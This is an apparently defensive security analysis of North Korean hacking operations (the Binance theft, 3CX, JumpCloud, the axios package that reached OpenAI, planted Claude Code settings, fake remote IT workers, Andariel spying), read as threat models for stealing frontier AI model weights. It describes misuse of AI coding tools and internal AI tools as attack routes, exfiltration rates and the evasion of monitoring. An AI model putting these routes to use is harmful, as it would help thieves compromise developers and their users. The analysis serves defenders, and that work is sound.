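Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their issuers can freeze them at a given address, and two issuers, Tether and Circle, began doing so about an hour after the first withdrawal. By then the hackers had exchanged about $786 million of stablecoins for currencies that no issuer can freeze. They sold some at 12 to 26 per cent below the market price, presumably because they expected to lose whatever they did not sell quickly.

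Binance put the total loss at $6.34 billion and said about $2.85 billion of it had been frozen or intercepted. TRM counted $6.36 billion and Elliptic $6.43 billion. CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* reports Elliptic's finding that the hackers still controlled about $3.28 billion, spread over more than 950 wallets. Binance covered its customers' losses with its own money. In December its emergency fund held $500 million, half its target.

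The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that on 31 October the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the theft and said it had seen members of the group converting the stolen assets into ether. TRM, Elliptic and Chainalysis also attributed the theft to North Korea with high confidence. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un's sister called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation". A denial was likely whether or not North Korea was responsible, so it is weak evidence either way. The fake recruiter and the rehearsals fit TraderTraitor's earlier thefts, although other criminals could copy both.

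### Whether AI played a part

Accounts of the theft appear to disagree about AI's role. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' methods, but The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. Elliptic later said much the same.

These statements do not conflict, because they are about different things. Elliptic studied only the laundering, while Binance described how its own AI tool gave the hackers a way to reach other employees. The National's article appeared on 30 October, four days before Binance disclosed that misuse. The hackers had moved money through about 20 automated services in less than three days, which made Elliptic wonder whether an AI agent was choosing the route. But when a transaction failed, the hackers' software often sent the same one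 again, where a capable agent would probably have tried something else. Elliptic's Tom Robinson thought the pattern fitted scripts that people had written and were supervising.

Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance did not say what the tool was or how the hackers used it to control the laptops. ITPro refers to a flaw in the tool, but the Binance passages it quotes do not mention one. The tool may have had permission to run programs on engineers' computers or read their credentials, in which case the hackers needed only a colleague's login. They might instead have tricked it with misleading instructions, which would have taken some knowledge of how AI systems fail. Until Binance explains how the tool was used, the theft is evidence that an internal AI tool can widen a break-in, but not that North Korea's hackers are skilled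 at attacking AI.

### A similar intrusion in 2025

Google has moderate confidence that UNC4899, another name for TraderTraitor, carried out an earlier theft from a different cryptocurrency company. According to The Hacker News's summary of Google's account, the hackers persuaded a developer to download a file for a supposed open-source project onto a personal device. The developer then sent the file to a work computer over AirDrop, Apple's system for passing files between nearby devices. An AirDrop transfer avoids any checks the company makes on email and web downloads.

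The developer opened the file in a code editor with a built-in AI assistant and inadvertently ran the malware the file contained. The hackers then got into the company's Google Cloud account, probably through the developer's open sessions. They changed the login rules on a gateway machine to let themselves in, and altered the container system so that new containers would download their malware.

Next they tampered with the build pipeline, the automated system that turns programmers' code into running software, and made it write access tokens into its logs. They used one token with high privileges to break out of a container into more sensitive parts of the system, where they found an insecurely stored database password. They then used the database to reset the passwords and login codes of several valuable customer accounts, and withdrew several million dollars.

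In both cases the hackers got a developer to run a stranger's code and then found a token that let them control how the company deployed its software. The 2025 intrusion seems to have needed at least as much skill in cloud systems, but it brought in about a thousandth as much money. The amount stolen is therefore a poor guide to the hackers' skill, because it depends heavily on what the token gives access to.

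### What a frontier developer has in common with Binance

The table lists the two intrusions alongside the corresponding parts of a frontier developer. The last column is an inference from how such companies generally work, and individual developers will differ.

| Part of the route | Binance, 2026 | UNC4899 intrusion, 2025 | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to staff | Fake job interview | Fake open-source project | Equally exposed |
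| Work computer that runs outside code | Coding assignment | File moved from a personal device | Usually present, though staff with access to weights can use separate machines |
| AI tools for staff | Led to two more computers | Code editor used to open the file | Present, and probably in heavier use |
| Power to deploy software | Token on a laptop | Token from the build pipeline | Present |
| Where the valuables are | Signing service for hot wallets | Customer database | Servers and storage that hold the weights |
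| Way out | Blockchain transfers | Withdrawals from customer accounts | Copying a very large file out of the network |
| Recovery | Nearly half frozen | Not reported | None |

Most of the route exists at AI developers as well as cryptocurrency exchanges. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it had expanded a single container system to 7,500 machines for its research. A hacker who could deploy a container on the servers that run a model might be able to read its weights, depending on whether the storage system allows access to any program running there or only to software that several people have approved.

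Exchanges can keep most of their money offline, and The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the loss at only about 4.4 per cent of what Binance held. An AI developer has a harder problem in this respect, because every server group that answers customers needs all of the model's weights. The developer can reduce the number of places that hold a copy, but a thief who reaches one group can still take the entire model.

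An AI developer has an advantage over Binance because it has nothing like a signing service. Binance's service was built to send money to outside addresses all day, so the hackers' requests resembled its normal work. The servers that run a model send out text, so a copy of the weights would stand out if anyone measured the traffic. For an AI developer, the more worrying part of the Binance theft is the nine days between 20 and 29 October. In that time, a thief could copy the 1.56 terabytes of the Kimi K3 model at about 16 megabits per second, whereas copying it in 20 minutes would require more than 10 gigabits per second.

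### The 57 attempts that Binance stopped

Binance also said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, more than one a week. In some, the attackers posed as job interviewers or tried to steal logins. In others, they hid malware in programmers' tools, software packages or imitation video-call apps.

One success in 58 tries is not a reliable estimate of the hackers' success rate, because Binance could not count attempts it failed to notice and only suspected North Korea in those it did notice. Several of the 57 may have belonged to one campaign. The total also depends on what Binance counted as an attack. In 2025 its security chief, Jimmy Su, said the company received fake CVs every day, which it believed came from North Korean hackers, as ITC.ua's *Північнокорейські хакери щоденно намагаються влаштуватися на роботу в Binance* reports. At that rate, fake applications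 alone would have passed 300 by early November 2026.

Zhao, speaking as a shareholder, described a campaign of many months or even years against "hundreds of employees and systems". If he is right, the hackers did far more work than the 57 attempts suggest. The steps in Binance's report would fit RAND's OC3, since perhaps ten people could have played the recruiters, written the malware and planned the withdrawals over five months. Pursuing hundreds of employees for longer might take a team closer to OC4.

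The June infection shows another weakness in the count. Binance caught it and replaced the laptop, so the company could reasonably have recorded the attack as stopped. But the hackers had already learned which engineers worked on the wallets.

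## North Korean attacks through software suppliers

Hackers who break into a software supplier can often reach its customers without deceiving their staff, because the customers install the supplier's software themselves. The hackers who robbed Binance, by contrast, had to deceive its engineers. Since 2023 North Korean groups have compromised a maker of phone software, a company that manages logins, and a very widely used piece of open-source code. In March 2026 their malware ran inside OpenAI, which found no evidence that they had accessed its intellectual property.

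### 3CX in 2023

3CX makes an app for phone and video calls that companies install on their staff's computers. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that 3CX has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. In March 2023 hackers used the app to spread malware. Mandiant investigated and found that the hackers had got into 3CX through another company's software. It said it had never before seen one supply-chain attack lead to another.

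The other company was Trading Technologies, which makes software for financial traders. It had discontinued a program called X_Trader in 2020. According to Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023), Mandiant found that the company's website still offered a version in 2022, the year Google linked a break-in at the site to North Korea. In CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain*, Trading Technologies said instead that it had stopped hosting the program after early 2020 and that nobody had any reason to download it.

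A 3CX employee installed a tampered copy on a personal computer. ReversingLabs, a software security company, cites 3CX's finding that the hackers entered 3CX's network two days later through the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use from outside the office. They logged in with the employee's work credentials, then moved through the network until they reached the systems that built the Windows and macOS versions of the app.

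The hackers probably had not planned to attack 3CX, a phone-software company. They had tampered with a program for traders, and someone at 3CX happened to install it. The hackers then recognised what they could reach from that computer, much as the Binance hackers did after an engineer installed a tampered program in June 2026.

Software companies digitally sign their programs so that a customer's computer can check who released a program and whether anyone has altered it since. The hackers added their malware before 3CX signed the app, so the signature was genuine and the check could not reveal the tampering.

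The malware collected information from infected computers, and the hackers then chose a few for a second stage. The security company Kaspersky saw them pursue only a handful of cryptocurrency firms. MITRE says they also targeted the defence sector. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many customers installed the tampered version.

Customers' security software began flagging 3CX's app around 22 March. Some customers asked on 3CX's forum whether the warnings were false, and about a week later security companies confirmed that the app was malicious. TechTarget's *Mandiant* reports that 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, at first blamed an infected outside library. Suspicion fell on FFmpeg, a popular video-processing package, because the malware was in a file named after it. FFmpeg's developers replied that they distribute only source code, so the compiled file could not have come from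 them. In April, the security company Mandiant traced the attack to X_Trader.

Mandiant calls the hackers UNC4736. It had moderate confidence that they were linked to AppleJeus, a long-running North Korean campaign to steal cryptocurrency, according to Digital Watch's *Mandiant*.

### How 3CX compares with SolarWinds

Researchers at first feared that the 3CX attack would be a repeat of the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019 and began sending out tampered updates in March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December, after becoming a victim itself. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers had carried out further hacking at about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

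The North Koreans may have had access to 3CX for nearly a year, since SiliconANGLE (2023) dates the X_Trader installation to April 2022. The Russians had access to their supplier for at least 15 months. Both groups followed up at only a small share of the companies they could have reached.

The larger difference was how long the tampered software went undetected. The Russians used theirs for about nine months, while the North Koreans' Windows app had probably been in circulation for only a few weeks when it was discovered. Part of the reason may be that defenders had spent two years preparing for a repeat of SolarWinds. One pair of cases cannot establish that North Korean hackers are generally easier to detect, but 3CX is some evidence that they could not keep a widespread infection hidden.

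A thief of model weights would not need a widespread infection, so the time the hackers spent inside 3CX's own network is more relevant. They were there for nearly a year, long enough to copy Kimi K3's weights twice at one megabit per second. But 3CX had no file that large or valuable to protect, so it had little reason to watch for slow copying.

The operation is also hard to place on RAND's scale. Thirteen months passed between the break-in at Trading Technologies' website in February 2022 and the discovery of the tampered 3CX app, slightly longer than RAND allows even for OC4. But the hackers may have spent much of that time on other work, so the dates alone do not show that this was an OC4 operation.

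### JumpCloud in 2023

JumpCloud manages logins and devices for other companies. Its customers install a program on their computers that lets their administrators change settings and run commands remotely. An intruder who controls JumpCloud's side of the service can also send commands to those computers, without tampering with a software update.

The Hacker News (2023) reports that hackers broke into JumpCloud on 22 June 2023 using a phishing message tailored to its recipient. By 27 June they had reached at least one customer, where Mandiant later found a malicious script. JumpCloud noticed the intrusion that day but at first believed it had not affected customers. vpnMentor writes that on 5 July JumpCloud found unusual activity in the part of its service that sends commands, and reset the keys that customers' software used to connect to the service.

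JumpCloud served more than 200,000 organisations. It said the attack affected fewer than five of them and fewer than ten devices, according to Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023). Mandiant believed the hackers wanted to reach JumpCloud's cryptocurrency customers and were mainly after credentials, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

JumpCloud's quick discovery of the hackers may explain the small number of victims as much as the hackers' restraint does. They had five days before JumpCloud noticed them and about two weeks before it found the malicious commands. Five days was still enough to get from a JumpCloud employee to a chosen customer's computer, and a team that already knows its targets can do a lot with access to a few machines.

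Mandiant blamed UNC4899, which it thinks is probably TraderTraitor. The hackers normally hid their location behind commercial VPNs, but TechTarget reports that Mandiant saw them connect directly from an IP address in Pyongyang, which makes the attribution unusually firm.

It is less clear whether the same people attacked 3CX. Mandiant treats the JumpCloud hackers and UNC4736 as separate groups, but Labyrinth Chollima, the security company CrowdStrike's name for the JumpCloud hackers, is also used for UNC4736. TraderTraitor continued to attack through suppliers in the thefts from DMM Bitcoin and Bybit.

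Frontier developers also need a system to manage their engineers' laptops. If an outside company runs it, anyone who breaks into that company may be able to run commands on those laptops. Keeping the computers that can reach model weights out of the service would close this route, but developers would then have to manage those computers separately.

### The axios package and OpenAI

Modern programs contain a lot of code that their developers did not write. Programmers list the packages of code they need, and an automated system downloads them from a public store such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. One of the most popular npm packages is axios, which programs use to exchange data over the web. It is unrelated to the news site Axios.

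On 31 March 2026 hackers published malicious versions of axios. SignMyCode's *OpenAI Revokes macOS Code Signing Cert After Axios Supply Chain Hit* describes how they deceived axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, with false offers of collaboration, a fake Slack workspace and video calls. Control of his account let them publish under his name. The malicious versions stayed online for about three and a half hours and gave the hackers remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux computers.

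Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that Microsoft also attributed it to this group, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. The group is separate from TraderTraitor, though SecurityWeek notes that it is also known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency.

CPO Magazine puts the affected packages' downloads at nearly 100 million a week. At a steady rate, about two million downloads would occur in three and a half hours, but many projects are set to install a fixed older version and would not have received the malware. The security company Huntress found signs of infection on 135 machines. Huntress monitors only some of the world's computers, so the true number was probably much higher.

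An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios, 1.14.1, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate OpenAI used to sign the ChatGPT desktop app, its Codex programming tools and its Atlas browser. An attacker who obtained that certificate could have tried to pass off malware as an OpenAI product.

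OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process ran the malware and loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software, or compromised its systems or intellectual property. It said that passwords and the keys customers use to access its models were also safe.

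OpenAI's claim about its systems must refer to everything outside the signing process, because malware ran in that process. The account is OpenAI's own, though the company had hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate. OpenAI did not name an attacker, so the link to North Korea depends on Google's and Microsoft's analysis of the package. Nothing in the account suggests that the hackers knew they had reached OpenAI or tried to go further.

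OpenAI blamed a configuration mistake. Its signing process used a label that can point to newer code over time, when it should have specified one exact version. OpenAI also had not set a minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept the malware out, since it was online for only a few hours.

OpenAI then sped up its introduction of such rules, but a second incident occurred before it had finished. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 13 May 2026) disclosed that malware from another npm package had infected two employees' computers, neither of which had the new settings yet. The malware got into some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's products.

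OpenAI did not attribute the second attack to anyone, so the attack is not evidence of North Korean skill. But it shows that malware in a common package can reach a frontier developer's internal code, which the axios malware is not known to have done. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials or that the attack had affected its production systems or intellectual property.

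### Tampering with the settings of Claude Code

UNC1069, the group behind the axios attack, later turned to the AI tools that programmers use. Google has since renamed the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) described attacks by the suspected group on cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe.

The hackers began with fake recruiter profiles and imitation video-call sites, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). The sites displayed a technical problem and prompted visitors to run a supposed repair script, which installed malware. From there, the hackers reached the companies' code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When a programmer next started Claude Code in the tampered repository, it downloaded a backdoor that Google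 calls SOMBERMEME.

*Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Claude Code's settings file can contain commands that Claude Code runs at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Anthropic designed the file for teams to share through their repository. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore run commands on the computers of colleagues who open it in Claude Code, so the hackers did not need a flaw in the program.

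Changing the settings was a way to spread inside a company the hackers had already entered. They also created access tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so that anyone looking through a list of tokens might mistake them for a legitimate tool's.

Google was cautious about who was responsible, referring to "suspected MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE" in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Tampering with a coding assistant's files would be weak evidence of North Korean involvement by itself, because criminals do it too. Google found that UNC6780, a group that sells stolen credentials, puts malicious files in the folders that coding assistants use, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

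Other North Korean hackers have used the settings of ordinary code editors in a similar way. Security Alliance, a group that helps victims of cryptocurrency theft, described three people who lost large sums within a month after fake recruiters sent them code. The victims had told their editor, VS Code, to trust the folder so that they could read the code or have an AI tool inspect it, but none of them had deliberately run it.

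At a frontier developer, a tampered settings file could reach many engineers. Cornelißen recommends that companies review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code. Requiring a second person to approve every change would stop a hacker with one stolen login, provided the reviewer knows what the commands in the file do.

### From a supplier to the weights

No published account of these attacks describes North Korean hackers reaching the servers or storage that hold a frontier model's weights. The table, which is inferred from the four cases, shows where the same methods would probably get them inside an AI developer and what they would still have to do after that.

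| Attack | Where it would bring the hackers | What they would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3CX | Staff computers that run the supplier's app | Find someone with access to the weights and take over that access |
| JumpCloud | Any computer that the outside service manages | Pick the right engineer and act before the supplier notices |
| axios | Programmers' computers and automated build systems | Get from there to the systems that hold the weights |
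| Claude Code settings | Computers of colleagues who open the tampered repository | Gain permission to change the repository first, then steal access to the weights |

In every case, the hackers would still have to copy the weights out of the network. Tampering with software that runs on the model servers would bring them much closer to the weights. Malware in a library that helps run the model could read the weights directly from the server's memory, whereas a signing process for desktop apps, like the one at OpenAI, has no obvious need to access them. Developers can keep the model servers separate from app signing by building the servers' software on different systems, from packages that their staff have checked.

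The hackers' choice of victims has two plausible explanations. These groups exist largely to raise money, so they may have ignored anyone without cryptocurrency. In that case, an order from Pyongyang could redirect them to an AI developer they had already infected. They may also have had too few skilled people to pursue more than a handful of victims at once. That shortage would protect AI companies only while stealing cryptocurrency paid better, since pursuing a single developer would not take many people.

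There is no public sign yet that North Korea has switched to targeting AI research and models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google reported in September 2026 that state spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the spring of that year. The state group it gave as an example was Chinese.

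## North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities

A technology company that unknowingly hires a North Korean gives him a computer and a login, so he does not have to break in. North Korea has placed thousands of programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names, mainly to earn money for the state. Some have also stolen code, cryptocurrency or technical data. The employers in one American case included a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

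### From a false identity to a salary

Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (June 2025), named after the company's term for these workers, describes how they first steal identities, rent them from willing people or invent them. They then create email accounts, LinkedIn profiles and code samples to support these identities. They have used the app Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen documents, and some have used the same photograph on several CVs.

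The workers use AI to identify the skills required in a job advert and write an application to match. They often apply through staffing agencies, which Microsoft considers their easiest way into a company. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes an October 2026 FBI notice saying that the workers also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to submit as many applications as possible.

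In interviews, some of the workers use voice-changing software to hide their accents, and others pay someone to take the interview for them. The FBI says the workers now pay Americans for a growing list of services, including appearing on camera, giving fingerprints and taking urine tests.

The employer then posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, but the laptop goes to a paid helper, who may keep dozens of such machines running in a "laptop farm". The helper either installs remote-control software or attaches a KVM switch, a device that carries the keyboard, screen and mouse signals over the internet. The switch works without a remote-control program on the laptop that the employer's security software could detect. The worker may be in China, Russia or North Korea, but the logins appear to the employer to come from a house in the United States.

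The workers' wages usually go to a bank account held by a helper or a shell company, and are then sent overseas. The US Department of Justice alleges that the chief executive of Chinyong, a North Korean employer of these workers, helped pass some of their laundered wages to the North Korean government. Chinyong belongs to the defence ministry, whereas TraderTraitor and the other main hacking groups work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

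### The number of workers, companies and dollars

The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the scheme's revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year. These estimates equal about a quarter to three-fifths of the $1.34 billion in North Korean cryptocurrency thefts that Chainalysis counted for 2024.

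Nobody has published a firm count of the workers. American agencies said in 2022 that a single worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. If every worker earned that much, it would take nearly 2,700 of them to bring in the estimated $800 million in a year. The true number is probably higher, unless the revenue estimate is too high.

The table shows four American cases. The figures come from Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* and *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (both 2026), Microsoft and Greig.

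| Case | Period | US employers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang (convicted) | 2021–2024 | more than 100 | more than $5 million |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince (convicted separately) | 2020–2024 | nearly 70 | more than $1.2 million |
| Two North Koreans and three helpers (charged January 2025) | 2018–2024 | at least 64 | at least $866,000 from ten of them |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena (charged 2026) | 2019–2026 | about 70 | more than $3 million |

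Together these cases account for about $10 million over eight years, little more than 1 per cent of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the scheme, much of which takes place outside the United States, or the Treasury's estimate may be too high.

The revenue per employer is also small, ranging from about $17,000 in the Knoot and Prince cases to $87,000 at the ten companies in the January 2025 indictment. An American software engineer usually earns more than that in a year, so many of the jobs were probably part-time or lasted only a few months.

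The scheme has continued despite several rounds of arrests. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In September 2026 investigators raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that even a US federal agency had hired one of the workers. Companies that rely on ordinary background checks are therefore likely to keep hiring some of these workers.

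### Wages, extortion and stolen data

Many of the workers seem to do the job, or get someone else to do it, and collect the pay. Knoot ran a laptop farm in Nashville for about a year, and at least four companies paid its workers more than $250,000. Help Net Security's account of the case mentions no stolen data, but the companies spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

Other workers turn to extortion, often after the employer discovers them. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water utilities, quotes an FBI notice of January 2025 about workers who held stolen code and data hostage until the company paid. In some cases they published the code. They had often copied whole code repositories to their own online accounts. The FBI described this as a pattern but did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell how common it is. In an October 2026 notice,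 the FBI added that workers have paid Americans to go to victims' offices and intimidate staff.

A few have stolen money directly. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*, from June 2025, describes four North Koreans charged over thefts from a blockchain company in Atlanta and a Serbian digital token company. One got his job in Atlanta around December 2020. Once his employer trusted him, it gave him projects with access to its cryptocurrency. In March 2022 he allegedly changed the code that controlled some of the cryptocurrency and took about $740,000. Another had allegedly already taken about $175,000 from the Serbian company. That company had also hired a third member of the group on his recommendation.

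The theft of technical data in the Wang case is the closest of these examples to an attack on an AI developer. One of the employers was a California defence contractor that develops "artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas used the company's laptop to access its files without permission. The stolen data included information covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

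The two Wangs pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also to identity theft conspiracy. They received sentences of 92 and 108 months. Their convictions make the hiring fraud well established but don't show who copied the files. The Justice Department called that person an "overseas co-conspirator", which could mean the hired worker or somebody who used the worker's access. The department did not describe the technology or say whether anyone in Pyongyang had asked for it.

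The access lasted about 74 days, long enough to copy weights the size of Kimi K3's at only 2 megabits per second. This is evidence that a false hire can keep access for long enough. But the contractor's files were presumably much smaller, so the case provides little evidence about whether a false hire could copy a file that large unnoticed.

Prosecutors have not publicly named a frontier developer as an employer in any of these cases, but they have named few employers at all. The Stack reports that the victims in the Wang case included software companies and chip manufacturers. A company that discovers a false hire may also prefer not to disclose it. AI developers that advertise remote programming jobs have probably received applications from these workers, since Binance said in 2025 that it received fake CVs every day.

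### How well they work without AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) examined how a large number of accounts linked to the scheme had used Claude, and concluded that the workers seemed unable to write basic code, fix errors or send a professional message without it. Some needed help to understand a smiley in a colleague's message. Even so, they passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with the daily work of someone who already had a job.

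Two months earlier, Microsoft had called the workers "highly skilled" and said that some employers counted them among their most talented staff. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, also says they often have high-level skills.

These accounts may describe different people. Anthropic could see only workers who used Claude, and the weakest programmers probably used it most. A worker who asks for help with everything might still be able to do some of it alone. Employers also cannot always tell who did the work they praise. The FBI says that North Koreans increasingly take a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, a fraction of the salary to do it.

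Microsoft (2026) reported in March that the workers were using AI to write to colleagues in a consistent style, answer technical questions and produce code in fields they did not know. It had seen hackers experiment with AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves, but not yet on a large scale. It also listed live voice changing and fake video overlays among the techniques it had observed, whereas in June 2025 it had not yet seen anyone combine AI voice and video in this way. Its specific examples of North Korean workers were still voice changers and altered photographs.

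Anthropic argues that North Korea could once send out only as many workers as its universities could train, and that AI has removed this limit. That is plausible, but the published figures are too rough to show whether the number of workers has grown. A worker hired by an AI developer would have less need for an outside AI account, since the employer would probably provide a coding assistant.

A weak programmer could still be dangerous by handing the login to a skilled hacker. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) found that state hackers sometimes collaborate with IT workers. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) points out that the team did not explain whether this happens regularly. If it does, any false hire could give TraderTraitor a way in. If it happens only occasionally, most false hires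 are a much smaller threat to model weights.

### What a false hire at an AI developer could reach

A North Korean hired as a remote engineer would start with a company computer, a valid login and colleagues who answer questions. The hackers who robbed Bybit had to deceive a developer at its supplier, Safe, to get control of a computer and a login. In April, Microsoft (2026) pointed out that a false hire's account can give access to the employer's email, chats and shared files. An engineer at a frontier developer would probably also have access to internal AI tools and at least some of the code repositories. That could be enough to steal research code and learn which colleagues manage the model servers.

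A KVM switch makes this kind of theft harder to detect because it transmits the laptop's screen to the worker, who can record code or research notes without sending a copy through the company's network. Recording terabytes of weights from a screen would take too long to be practical, so the thief would still need to read the weight files and send them out.

Most ordinary engineers, including those in web jobs, have little reason to read model weights. Anthropic found that 61 per cent of the workers' activity on Claude was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and only 3 per cent was programming servers. But a worker's first job does not reliably predict their later access. In the Atlanta theft, the employee waited about 15 months and used access that came with a later project.

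Meeting new staff in person would make the fraud harder and more expensive. The governments that issued the July 2026 alert recommend in-person interviews, but warn that the workers increasingly send stand-ins to face-to-face meetings, so a single visit to collect a laptop would be a fairly weak check. The company would do better to compare the visitor with recordings of the interviews, and to have anyone who might gain access to model weights work regularly in an office with colleagues who know them.

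Hardware security keys, small devices that an employee plugs in or taps to log in, would help less against this scheme than against outside hackers. They stop someone who has stolen only a password, but here the helper already has the laptop and could also keep the key and tap it when asked. Requiring a fingerprint would make this more awkward, although the helper could register their own finger unless the company set up the key in person.

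Employers can also look for signs of remote control. Microsoft recommends watching for unapproved remote-access programs, public VPNs and "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. It has seen many such alerts in new hires' first two months. These checks would catch careless workers, but a worker who always connects through a KVM switch at a single address could evade most of them.

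Limits on access to the weights matter most because they still work after the company has hired the wrong person. If no employee can read the weights alone, and the servers send out only small amounts of data, someone hired under a false identity has to defeat those controls like any other attacker. A rule that two people must approve access is weaker if North Korea has placed both of them. The Serbian company's two hires show that this can happen, so the second approver should come from a different team and should not have been hired on the first one's recommendation.

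## North Korean spying on defence, aerospace and nuclear research

North Korea's hackers also steal technical information, mainly for the country's weapons programmes. They copy files and leave the originals behind, as a thief of model weights would. American prosecutors say that one theft from a defence contractor in 2022 involved more data than the weights of Kimi K3.

### What Andariel looks for

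Andariel belongs to the 3rd Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau and works from Pyongyang and from Sinuiju, a city on the Chinese border. According to the FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), issued jointly with other American, British and South Korean agencies, the group tries to steal information about subjects including tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft, missile defences, satellites, uranium enrichment, shipbuilding and 3D printing. The hackers look for contract specifications, parts lists and design drawings.

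From these choices, the agencies judged that one of Andariel's main jobs is to gather specific kinds of information requested for North Korea's nuclear and defence programmes. Michael Barnhart, then at Mandiant, told Breaking Defense (2024) that when Kim Jong Un wants a missile programme, Andariel finds the blueprints. The agencies' list includes robot machinery and simulation services but not AI models.

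Andariel's hackers usually break into networks through web servers with publicly known flaws that the owners have not fixed, and they attack many organisations at the same time. The advisory lists more than 40 flaws that they had researched. Once inside, they have used malware that searches files for military terms in English and Korean. They pack the files they want into compressed archives and send them to cloud storage or to servers they control. Sometimes they log in to their own cloud storage accounts directly from the victim's network, which may look normal at a company whose staff use the same service.

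### Hospital ransoms and stolen files

In July 2024 a Kansas grand jury indicted Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel. The indictment, *United States of America v. Rim Jong Hyok* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he and others extorted money from American hospitals and used some of it to pay for spying. In May 2021 they encrypted four servers at a Kansas hospital, including the one that handled X-rays, and demanded two bitcoin. Helpers in Hong Kong converted some of the ransom into Chinese yuan, and someone withdrew the cash in China, next to the bridge to Sinuiju.

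In June 2022 the hackers used a ransom from a Colorado clinic to pay for the cloud account through which they rented servers. Five months later they used one of those servers to break into a defence contractor in Massachusetts.

The ransoms were small by North Korean standards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks* reports seizures of about $500,000 and $114,000. Andariel's need for this money suggests that its servers cost little, and perhaps that it received little of the large sums of cryptocurrency other groups were stealing. If so, North Korea's total takings are a poor guide to what one group can spend on an operation.

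The table lists the spying victims in the indictment.

| Victim | Intrusion began | Access lasted | Amount taken | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Office of Inspector General | February 2022 | over three months | over 17 GB | Unclassified data |
| Satellite maker, California | March 2022 | over a month | not stated | Not stated |
| Military equipment maker, Michigan | April 2022 | seven months | not stated | Not stated |
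| Randolph Air Force Base | April 2022 | over two weeks | nearly 1 GB | Unclassified data |
| Robins Air Force Base | April 2022 | over ten days | over 1 GB | Unclassified data, including staff details and passwords |
| Defence contractor, Oregon | April 2022 | over a month | over 3,000 GB, compressed | Unclassified data, including limited technical information on maritime and uranium-processing projects |
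| Military aircraft contractor, Massachusetts | November 2022 | several months | over 30 GB | Materials used in military aircraft and satellites, much of it from 2010 or earlier |
| Energy company, Shenzhen | 2022 | not stated | not stated | Research and development data |
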